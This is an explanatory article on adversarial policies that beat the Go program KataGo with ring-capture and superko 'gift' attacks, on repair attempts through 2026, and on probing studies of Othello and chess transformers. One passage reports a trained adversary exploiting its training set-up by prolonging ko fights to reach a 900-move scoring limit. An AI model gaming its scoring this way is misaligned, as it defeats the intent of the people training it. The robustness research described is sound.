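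Black's stones around the square group gradually form a ring with the white stones inside it. At move 74, White starts to build a second wall around the outside of the ring. This takes more than a hundred moves, and KataGo often doesn't need to answer White's moves directly because it is strong in that area. Once the ring is enclosed between the white stones inside and outside, it can survive only by making two eyes, connecting to another black group or capturing some of the stones that surround it.

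KataGo, playing Black, could still have saved the ring on its last turn before move 189. Pelrine marks a simple move that would have saved it and kept Black far ahead, and thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

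In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until near the end and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, KataGo has 4,096 visits per move and its estimate swings back and forth:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
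| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273. A ko fight was under way during these moves, and the search may have reached the capture on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly.

### More search, and a better hidden trap

The adversary used 600 visits per move against every setting of KataGo. Its results against the ordinary, unpatched version were:

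| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Against the patched version, the attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits. The last two rows of the table are based on few games, so the true win rate at 10 million visits could be about 12 percentage points higher or lower. That setting is impractical for most purposes because a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

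The games were rarely close. In the sample for 10 million visits on the project website's *Cyclic attack* page, the adversary won by 90 to 168 points and lost twice, by 128 and 283 points. It gives up most of the board to build the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train the KataGo network. A version from roughly halfway through training, when it had used 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million games in training, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

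The researchers also tracked how the strategy changed during training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was attacking large groups with few liberties, surrounded by kos and by single stones that KataGo could have captured. Most of these groups were not rings. KataGo would often fill one of a group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and then lose both. These attacks worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. Rings became the usual target at about 270 million steps, and the adversary began to win consistently against strong search only near 500 million.

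The main change in between was how far ahead KataGo had to look. The researchers counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game until the capture. The average was 6.4 in games won by an adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits, and 8.4 for the final adversary, playing against 10 million visits. Berliner had warned that a deeper search only moves the horizon, and here the adversary also learned to set its trap further ahead.

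Extra search helped in the easier cases. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits in each. The search still depended on networks that misjudge rings, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

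The games that KataGo won are not good evidence that it detected the danger. In ten of them, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of these, the adversary could have captured KataGo's group but let it escape, in some cases because its model of KataGo did no search and so didn't predict the move that saved the group. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway to finish the game.

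The attack also needs room. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, the adversary did not build rings and did not win.

### Novices beat the adversary, and Pelrine beat KataGo

Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page of game records. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

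These tests were somewhat unfair to the adversary, because its search assumed that human opponents would play like KataGo. The researchers doubted that a more accurate model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. The adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, but it plays Go badly enough that novices can beat it.

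Pelrine studied the adversary's games, learned the attack, and played it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring but was too far behind to win. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, so it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He later beat KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, using a network at least as strong as the one in the main experiments.

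His account of the method has the same stages as the adversary's games. He sets up an inner group for the program to surround, surrounds the program's ring from outside, and makes the capture certain before the program starts to defend. Throughout, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. Completing the ring at move 95 was KataGo's best move, so its mistake came later, when it failed to protect the ring.

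The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking, but weaker players may be able to use the attack too. A poster in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions that a 5 kyu player, ranked far below Pelrine, had reported a success two months earlier. People who studied the records learned a general plan that works in many positions, so they did not need to memorise a sequence of moves.

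### Other Go programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other open-source programs modelled on DeepMind's. Both searched at least as deeply as they needed to beat top professionals. These win rates are low, but an opponent of novice strength would normally never win.

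Pelrine did much better by hand, probably because he could adapt to the opponent. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits per move, and also beat it when it used 100,000. Gleave and colleagues report that other players used the method to beat Sai and Tencent's Fine Art.

Wu had seen the flaw before. In the thread about Pelrine, he writes that he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021, and that they all misjudged rings in the same way. An opponent might need different moves to draw each program into a ring position. Until the adversary appeared, nobody seems to have realised that an opponent could produce such positions in game after game.

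Gleave and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's approach is itself vulnerable. But the programs that Wu tested share both self-play training and convolutional networks, so their common flaw does not show which of the two is responsible.

### Does the network count liberties twice?

Wu's explanation starts from the design of a convolutional network. Each layer computes new values for a point from the values at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone travels across the board one step per layer.

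In a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network may start at some stone and follow the group in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. It may then treat the group as safe if the total is high.

In a line of five connected stones with 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 liberties, none of them shared, the middle stone receives a total of 3 from its left and 3 from its right, and the sum of 6 is correct. If a longer group, still with six liberties, forms a ring, the running total keeps growing because a ring has no end. It reaches 12 after the second trip round and 18 after the third, so a group that is about to run out of liberties looks very safe.

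A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, and that is harder to learn. Wu estimates that the simple method works in more than 99.9% of natural games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. Large rings are rare and often safe for other reasons, so the mistake seldom leads to a loss in self-play.

The hypothesis may also help explain why KataGo detects the danger so late. The network's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so a ring with more has no mark. By the time a mark appears, the group may be beyond saving.

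RobertJasiek objected in the thread that nobody had examined the network's internals to find out whether it had any concept of a living group, let alone a wrong one. He suspected that the explanation was guesswork. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" and listed his reasons for believing the explanation anyway.

The main evidence comes from editing positions. Besides the policy and the value, KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and therefore whether a group will live. Wu changed positions one feature at a time and watched how this prediction changed. The large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a ring, but not when a group was merely surrounded. Years earlier, he had also trained smaller networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. They predicted that stones near a group's eyes were safe, but not stones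 further along the same group. That pattern supports the idea that information about eyes travels along the group, although it does not show that anything is counted twice.

Wang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical positions in which the ring was closed in one and broken in the other, for instance by changing the colour of one stone. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently, which is hard to explain unless the network responds to the ring itself.

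The researchers then compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. Each layer computes separate grids of numbers, called channels. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, while earlier layers had no comparable difference. These channels did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an unrelated stone. They differed less when the group in the ring was safe anyway.

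The same channels changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. The old and new networks differed only slightly in the early layers, but the differences became pronounced at around layers 16 to 22. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that layer 26 may be where the error shows most clearly rather than where it begins.

These measurements show that something inside the network distinguishes closed rings from broken ones and is linked to the bad evaluations, but they do not show that the network counts liberties. Testing Wu's hypothesis directly would require finding such a count inside the network and checking whether it exceeds the true number on rings. If changing the suspect channels made the evaluation recover, that would at least show that they cause the error.

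A later result counts against explaining the weakness by convolution alone. The team built a Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The program was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, according to the project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The shortage of large rings in self-play would affect both kinds of network.

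## Attempts to repair KataGo, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, Wu began adding positions with rings to KataGo's training. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system learns from situations that attackers have used against it. Tseng and colleagues, who include several of the original attackers, tested this repair and two of their own. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for one repair, and replaced the convolutional network with a transformer for the other.

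Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be an easy case because KataGo is strong, the attacker has few options, and the defence against the cyclic attack is simple enough to explain to a novice. The defender captures the adversary's stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and no way to gain more, before the adversary can capture the ring. According to the researchers, an amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment would almost always manage this.

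### Starting games from ring positions

Wu wrote a set of positions based on the adversary's strategy, and 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from them. The results of these games could correct the value network's judgement of rings. Online players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Wu added some of these, and the share of games starting from the added positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

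The repair worked against the adversary that had prompted it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original cyclic adversary. The unrepaired network had lost every such game.

The attackers then went back to training. They took an existing adversary and let it play against the repaired KataGo, as before. These are the results for the cyclic adversaries:

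| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Won by the adversary | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares include the training of the earlier adversaries that each new one started from, so they overstate the compute needed to renew the attack. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 more V100 days of training, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train that network. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

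In February 2024, between the last two networks in the table, Wu added positions from the adversary that beat the December network to KataGo's training. With 4,096 visits, KataGo's losses to that adversary fell from 65% to 3% of games. The next adversary built larger, more oblong rings. It had never trained against the December network, but it beat that network in 35% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained against it. The weakness to large rings therefore existed before the February repair, which had fixed a different weakness.

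Pelrine learned both attacks from the game records. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes more than 20 failed attempts with the earlier attack before he beat the December network at 512 visits. KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. In the game he won, he disguised the last threat with a move that took a liberty from the ring and also threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to it. KataGo gave up the tail. It still had one turn to save the ring but played elsewhere.

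He won with the larger ring on his third attempt, against the same network with 4,096 visits. So the first repair had made one version of the attack hard for a human expert to carry out but left another fairly easy.

### The two-stone gift

The December 2023 network had another weakness that did not involve rings. An adversary trained with 6% of the compute used to train the network won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits. They had started the adversary from an early version of the cyclic adversary that did not yet consistently use rings, hoping it would find a different attack.

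At first it exploited the training set-up by prolonging ko fights until the game reached a limit of 900 moves, where the software scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of its training games ended this way. The researchers made such games count as losses, and later as worse than any normal loss, and the stalling stopped.

The attack the adversary eventually learned depends on a shape called "sending two, returning one". Suppose A, B and C are three points in a row, and KataGo, playing White, has a stone on B. A black group with only one eye elsewhere surrounds A and B, and white stones surround C.

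| Stage | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the gift | empty | White | empty |
| White plays A, the gift | White | White | empty |
| Black plays C and captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
| White wants to play B and capture one stone | empty | White | empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so positional superko forbids White's recapture. White has to play somewhere else, and Black then fills B. This connects the stone on C to Black's group and leaves A as its second eye, so a group that should have died lives. White could have prevented this by playing C instead of A.

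Even if the recapture were legal, White would gain nothing, because the board would look as it did before the gift and it would be Black's turn, as if White had passed. A player who expected to recapture could therefore consider the gift harmless, but would still have no reason to offer it.

After the capture, White's only way out is to make a threat elsewhere that Black must answer. That exchange changes the board, so White can recapture without repeating a position. An attacker therefore has to leave KataGo few such threats.

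In one game on the project's website, KataGo uses 512 visits per move and by move 24 estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is not yet dangerous, and repeats the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so a gift there would now bring the adversary's group back to life. KataGo offers one at move 344. The adversary captures, the superko rule prevents KataGo from recapturing, and two moves later the group has two eyes. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it does the same thing on the left side, and it loses by 10.5 points.

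#### A rule in the code but not in the judgement

KataGo's code blocks the illegal recapture. Its network receives a grid marking the moves that superko forbids and a setting for the version of the rule in force.

Before the gift, the grid marks nothing because no move would repeat a position. It marks B only after Black has captured, which is too late to prevent the gift. To avoid the gift, the network would have to work out from the rule setting and the shape on the board what will be illegal two moves later.

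Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not vary with the superko setting. They should have varied, because the setting can decide whether a large group lives. Situational superko allows the recapture, since the two matching positions have different players to move, while positional superko forbids it. The test changes only the rule, so it is better evidence than the lost games that superko does not affect the network's outputs here. It doesn't show that the same is true in every other position.

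Wu's best guess is that the network has generalised too far from ordinary games, where which version of superko is in force almost never affects who is winning. Similar shapes are fairly common in those games, but the moves usually come in a different order, superko doesn't matter, and the gift really is harmless. The code enforced the rule in every self-play game, but this so rarely changed the result that training did little to teach the network to use the superko setting in its input. An engine can therefore receive a rule as input and always obey it, but still evaluate a position as if the rule did not exist.

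#### Why search helps sooner here

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the research, gwern suggested that the gift attack might be a horizon problem, with the disaster too many moves away for the network to detect. Wu replied that no horizon effect was involved, because the policy and the value both have a blind spot only two or three moves deep.

A search can quickly get past such a blind spot if it gives the right line enough visits. It tries the gift and then the capture, after which the code removes the recapture from White's legal moves. One move later, Black has a group with two ordinary eyes, which the value network has no special difficulty judging. With 512 visits, the search often missed this line, presumably because the policy directed too few visits to it.

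A ring stays in place, and the network keeps misjudging it, until the capture is very near. In the original cyclic attack, KataGo with 10 million visits had its last chance to save the game about eight moves before the capture. A search that considered four moves at every turn would examine 4³ = 64 final positions to look three moves ahead, and 4⁸ = 65,536 to look eight moves ahead. KataGo's search is more selective, but the number of positions it must examine also grows exponentially with depth.

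Pelrine's attempts fit this account. He beat the December network with the gift attack at 1 visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits, he could still set up the shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo did not give away the stones. The adversary's attack succeeded at 512 visits, perhaps because it was better at balancing the value of moves elsewhere, which kept KataGo from preferring another move or searching the gift closely.

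This weakness was also easier to fix through training. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data in February 2024, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. This is good evidence that the network is no longer vulnerable to this version of the attack. Finding out whether it has learned what superko implies would require repeating Wu's test on shapes that were not in the added positions.

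### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu always repaired KataGo after someone had found an attack, whereas Tseng and colleagues tried to defend it against possible attacks in advance. They started with the unrepaired KataGo network of 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During its own training, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, which was meant to preserve its general strength.

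In every round, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though its opponents played the rest of the game badly, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little. It also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired network won 66% of games against the final one with both at 4,096 visits, though both were still far above human level.

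The final KataGo then faced three new adversaries. One came from the ninth round of attack. The other two had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, which makes them more like outside attackers.

| Adversary | Share of KataGo's training compute | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
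| "Stall" | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three attacked rings. The atari adversary, named after the Go term for a stone or group with one liberty left, fills the board with stones that KataGo could capture at once. It also gets KataGo to build its ring out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them, and it is normally a strong connection because the pairs can still be joined if the opponent plays in the gap. At the end, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo could capture one of the loose stones, but it connects the joint instead. This fills the ring's own last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring.

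The stall adversary is named for passing on its first few moves. Both of these adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo's 512, so they might have won by searching more. To check, the researchers reduced the visits of these two and of the gift adversary. The three still won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

The nine rounds provided some protection at high visit counts. The atari and stall adversaries won almost no games at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the unrepaired network in 97% of games. But the ninth-round adversary, which had trained only against play at 512 visits or fewer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers could not predict which attacks would still work against deeper search.

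The rounds differed mainly in the group inside the ring. It was very large in the second round and small in the middle rounds, then contained kos, and was a small diamond in the last round. A human who can defend against one of these variations can defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that its internal representations do not carry over smoothly from one variation to the next.

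Wu found the differences between the adversaries less striking. He argued that once an adversary finds a variation that works, training does little to push it towards others, so the one it ends up with is largely arbitrary. The number of possible variations is enormous. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be in a capturing race with the stones around it. Fights between ordinary groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over well enough to rings.

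Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defender. Learning to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding one. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if faster methods could find them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is being attacked.

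The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the KataGo versions they trained on, but the ninth-round adversary beat all of those versions, even with deep search. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining a poor plan, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence works.

### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

If the error comes from the convolutional design, as Wu's double-counting hypothesis suggests, a vision transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues built a 16-layer one that divides the board into patches of two by two points. They put it into KataGo, kept the same inputs and outputs, and trained it from scratch through self-play for 563 V100 days.

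The transformer was weaker than KataGo's best networks with the same amount of search, but with 65,536 visits per move it played at about the level of the best humans. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other largely because of a weakness that early versions of KataGo had shared. In that game, described on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the professional Ryan Li chose a complicated opening called the "flying dagger". Wu had added positions from this and other complicated openings to KataGo's training by hand, but the transformer had never trained on them and made mistakes.

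The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without having trained against one. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The further training took 409 V100 days, nearly three-quarters of what the transformer's training had taken, and the adversary's training in total used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer's. The result shows that the weakness exists in a transformer, but it is much weaker evidence of how much compute an attacker would need to exploit a large one.

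The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to follow a group all the way round a ring, even when distant patches can exchange information. Tseng and colleagues argue that, if so, smaller boards should make the problem easier. But the transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, and with 512 visits it misjudged a ring that they had built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

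They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. The adversary that had specialised in beating the transformer beat this network too, so the flaw it exploited was not unique to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to rings early in training, and the vulnerability tended to grow as they became stronger. The transformer became vulnerable somewhat later, at a higher level of play, which suggests a slight advantage.

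Alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers may have a larger effect. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network with this design and reports a large drop in the cyclic adversary's average success rate, from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues note that the network was still vulnerable to some ring positions. It had also not been tested against an adversary trained to beat it, a test the other repairs failed.

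Convolution is not a necessary cause, so the main suspected cause is self-play, in which large rings of stones rarely appear. The experiments do not isolate the effect of self-play, because every program in them learned that way. Training a transformer against a varied set of opponents would test this more directly.

### KataGo in 2026

In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the Go teaching site Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he and others kept adding examples. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of liberties, eyes and kos to cover by hand, and some unusual combination with a large enough ring will still defeat the network. He says people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

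Like rings, very large boards are unfamiliar to KataGo and cause it trouble. Its software can play on boards of up to 50 by 50, but its official networks train on boards no larger than 19 by 19. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, these networks "start to behave nonsensically" once the sides of the board are 30 or more points long. This happens without an adversary, even though the rules are the same at every size. A volunteer known as Friday9i spent months training a version on larger boards, and it almost always beats the official networks at those sizes.

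In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two handicap stones and beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (International Business Times, 2026) describes ordinary play, with Shin securing territory and avoiding complicated fights in the final game. Shin thought it impossible to beat the program on even terms, though Pelrine had done so with the cyclic attack.

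KataGo's developers have since changed its network design. On 29 July 2026 they released the first official version that supports transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August, and self-play began switching to them. According to the September update log on KataGo's training site, problems in training were probably still holding the transformers back, but by November one of them was the highest-rated network in the run.

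As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on these transformers. Tseng and colleagues also did not test the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because their attack software did not support them. Results from their own transformer may not fully apply to the new ones, since it was much weaker and had no ring positions added to its training. If an old adversary lost to the new networks, that would be weak evidence of their robustness, because every repair so far has held up well against old adversaries. A better test would be to train a new adversary against them more than once, since a single run can get stuck.

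## Models that learned Othello and chess from move lists alone, 2020 to 2025

An engine's code enforces the rules, so its games cannot show whether a network could learn them. To find out, researchers trained sequence models only on lists of moves, without a legal-move filter. Each model starts with random weights and receives each move as one or more arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input shows that there is a board, which squares are adjacent, or that the rules forbid some moves.

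The researchers then check whether the model's most probable next move is legal in games the model has not trained on, and whether they can read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. According to *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), several people trained chess models this way in 2020 but were mainly interested in how well the models played.

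### Chess from 200,000 games

Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether a model tracks the board. They trained an 85-million-parameter transformer on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games, writing each move as a starting square and a destination, so "f1b5" moves a piece from f1 to b5. They then gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game and the starting square of the next move, such as f1, and recorded its most probable destination. If a bishop stands on f1 and the model ranks g1 highest, it has probably failed to track which piece is there, because bishops do not move sideways. If it ranks g2 highest when White has a pawn there, it has probably failed to track the pawn.

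After training on 200,000 games, the model picked a legal destination in 97.7% of 1,000 test positions, compared with 74.0% after 15,000 games. It would probably make legal moves less often if it also had to choose the piece, because the test supplied one that could legally move. The researchers also sorted the illegal moves by cause. The last column of the table comes from a harder test, in which the model had to pick a destination for a different piece from the one the human player had moved.

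| Illegal moves per 1,000 positions | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games | 200,000 games, different piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The piece cannot move that way | 168 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Another piece is in the way | 48 | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| The player's own king ends up in check | 40 | 25 | 12 | 49 |

More data almost eliminated the first kind of error but reduced the other two more slowly. To judge whether a path is clear or a king is safe, the model has to work out the positions of several pieces from the move list. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may be imitating its training games here rather than applying a general method.

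On the harder test, the model did worst when the king was in check and another piece had to respond, choosing an illegal move in 16 of 33 such positions. In one of them, Black's queen had a single legal move, to c7, where White could attack it, but the model moved it to c6. Strong players seldom make moves like the one to c7. Their games contain no illegal moves and few legal blunders, so a model trained on them learns little about the difference between the two.

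The model was more reliable at locating pieces than at moving them legally. In one variant of the training, the researchers inserted a letter for the moving piece before 15% of the moves. This let them end an ordinary move list with a letter, such as "N" for knight, and check which square the model predicted next. When the letter matched the piece that the player had actually moved, the model predicted the square of a piece of that type with a legal move in all 1,000 positions. When the letter was for a different type of piece, it did so in 99.6% of positions. Most of the remaining illegal moves were therefore probably not caused by losing track of where the moving piece stood.

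When the researchers limited the 50,000-game model to the last 50 symbols of the game history, or about 25 moves counting both players, its legal rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is harder for a model that receives only move lists. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The move list shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour, which may have changed many times since.

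In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on Othello move lists. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other from about 112,000 championship games between people. In games held out from training, the move the model rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version. An untrained network chose illegal moves 93.29% of the time.

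Memorising games cannot explain the low error rate. The researchers trained another network on 20 million random games that never started with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it had not trained on. Its training games may have included some of the same positions, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the move lists leading to them were new.

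### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. For many positions, they recorded the numbers that one layer produced after the last move, along with the true contents of every square. They then trained a small classifier, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether a square was empty, black or white, and tested it on positions held back from training.

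A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might use it to work out the board by itself. The researchers therefore ran the same probes on an untrained network. They also compared a linear probe, which only adds up the numbers with different weights and so can compute very little, with a probe that had an extra layer. These are the lowest error rates per square that they found in any layer:

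| Network | Linear probe | Probe with an extra layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The larger probe gained almost nothing on the untrained network, so it was not simply computing the board from the moves. Its success shows that the board can be read from the trained network's activity. A network can carry information that does not affect its output, so a separate test is needed to show that the network uses the board to choose moves. Another is needed to show that it also relies on the board in unfamiliar positions or for other tasks.

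Li and colleagues tested whether the network trained on random games used the board that the probe read from it. They chose a square that held a white disc, such as E6, and changed the network's activity in small steps until the probe read the disc as black. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise reintroduce information from before the edit. They did not change the move list. If the network used the board that the probe read, its moves should now be legal on the edited board.

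To score the result, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the network's most probable moves and added up the moves that were wrongly included or missing. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are outside the training distribution by definition, so the results are good evidence that the network uses the board and that its rules for legal moves extend somewhat beyond familiar positions. However, each edit changed only one square of a position from an ordinary game, so most of the board remained familiar.

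### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for those trained on black and white.

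The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network can process every turn the same way if it stores discs as "mine" and "yours". A black disc is then "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for black discs would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form the researchers did not look for.

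The new probes also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activity of each layer:

edited activity = original activity + strength × probe direction

The probe direction is the set of weights that the linear probe uses to detect a state such as "mine". When the researchers added this direction to the model's activations to flip a disc, the model made 0.10 errors per position, about as few as with the more complicated method. When they removed a disc instead, the model made 0.02 errors per position, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

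Their results for late positions fit less well with the idea that the network works out the board first and then the legal moves. From about move 30, Othello-GPT often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read a correct board. This was still true when Nanda and colleagues checked only the squares that made the moves legal. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game.

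Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so Othello-GPT may have a shortcut that depends mainly on which squares are empty. It doesn't rely only on this shortcut, because edits to late positions still changed its moves as expected, with 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edits. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and a correct move isn't enough to tell which one it used.

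Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board, and that their board features were very similar.

### Chess from 16 million games

Othello-GPT's clearest results came from the version trained on random games, and the methods worked poorly on the version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set was too small. He trained two chess models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read standard chess notation one character at a time, so they had to learn to spell moves as well as choose them.

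| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against the weakest level of Stockfish 16 | 46% | 64% |
| Squares that a linear probe read correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same probe on an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |

The score counts a draw as half a win, and Karvonen estimates this level of Stockfish at a rating of about 1300, roughly that of a casual club player. An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square in every four boards. In a sample of 100 games, all had left the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying games from memory.

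Karvonen then deleted pieces from the models' internal boards. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the model's activations, and sampled five new moves. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The unedited share was low mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece.

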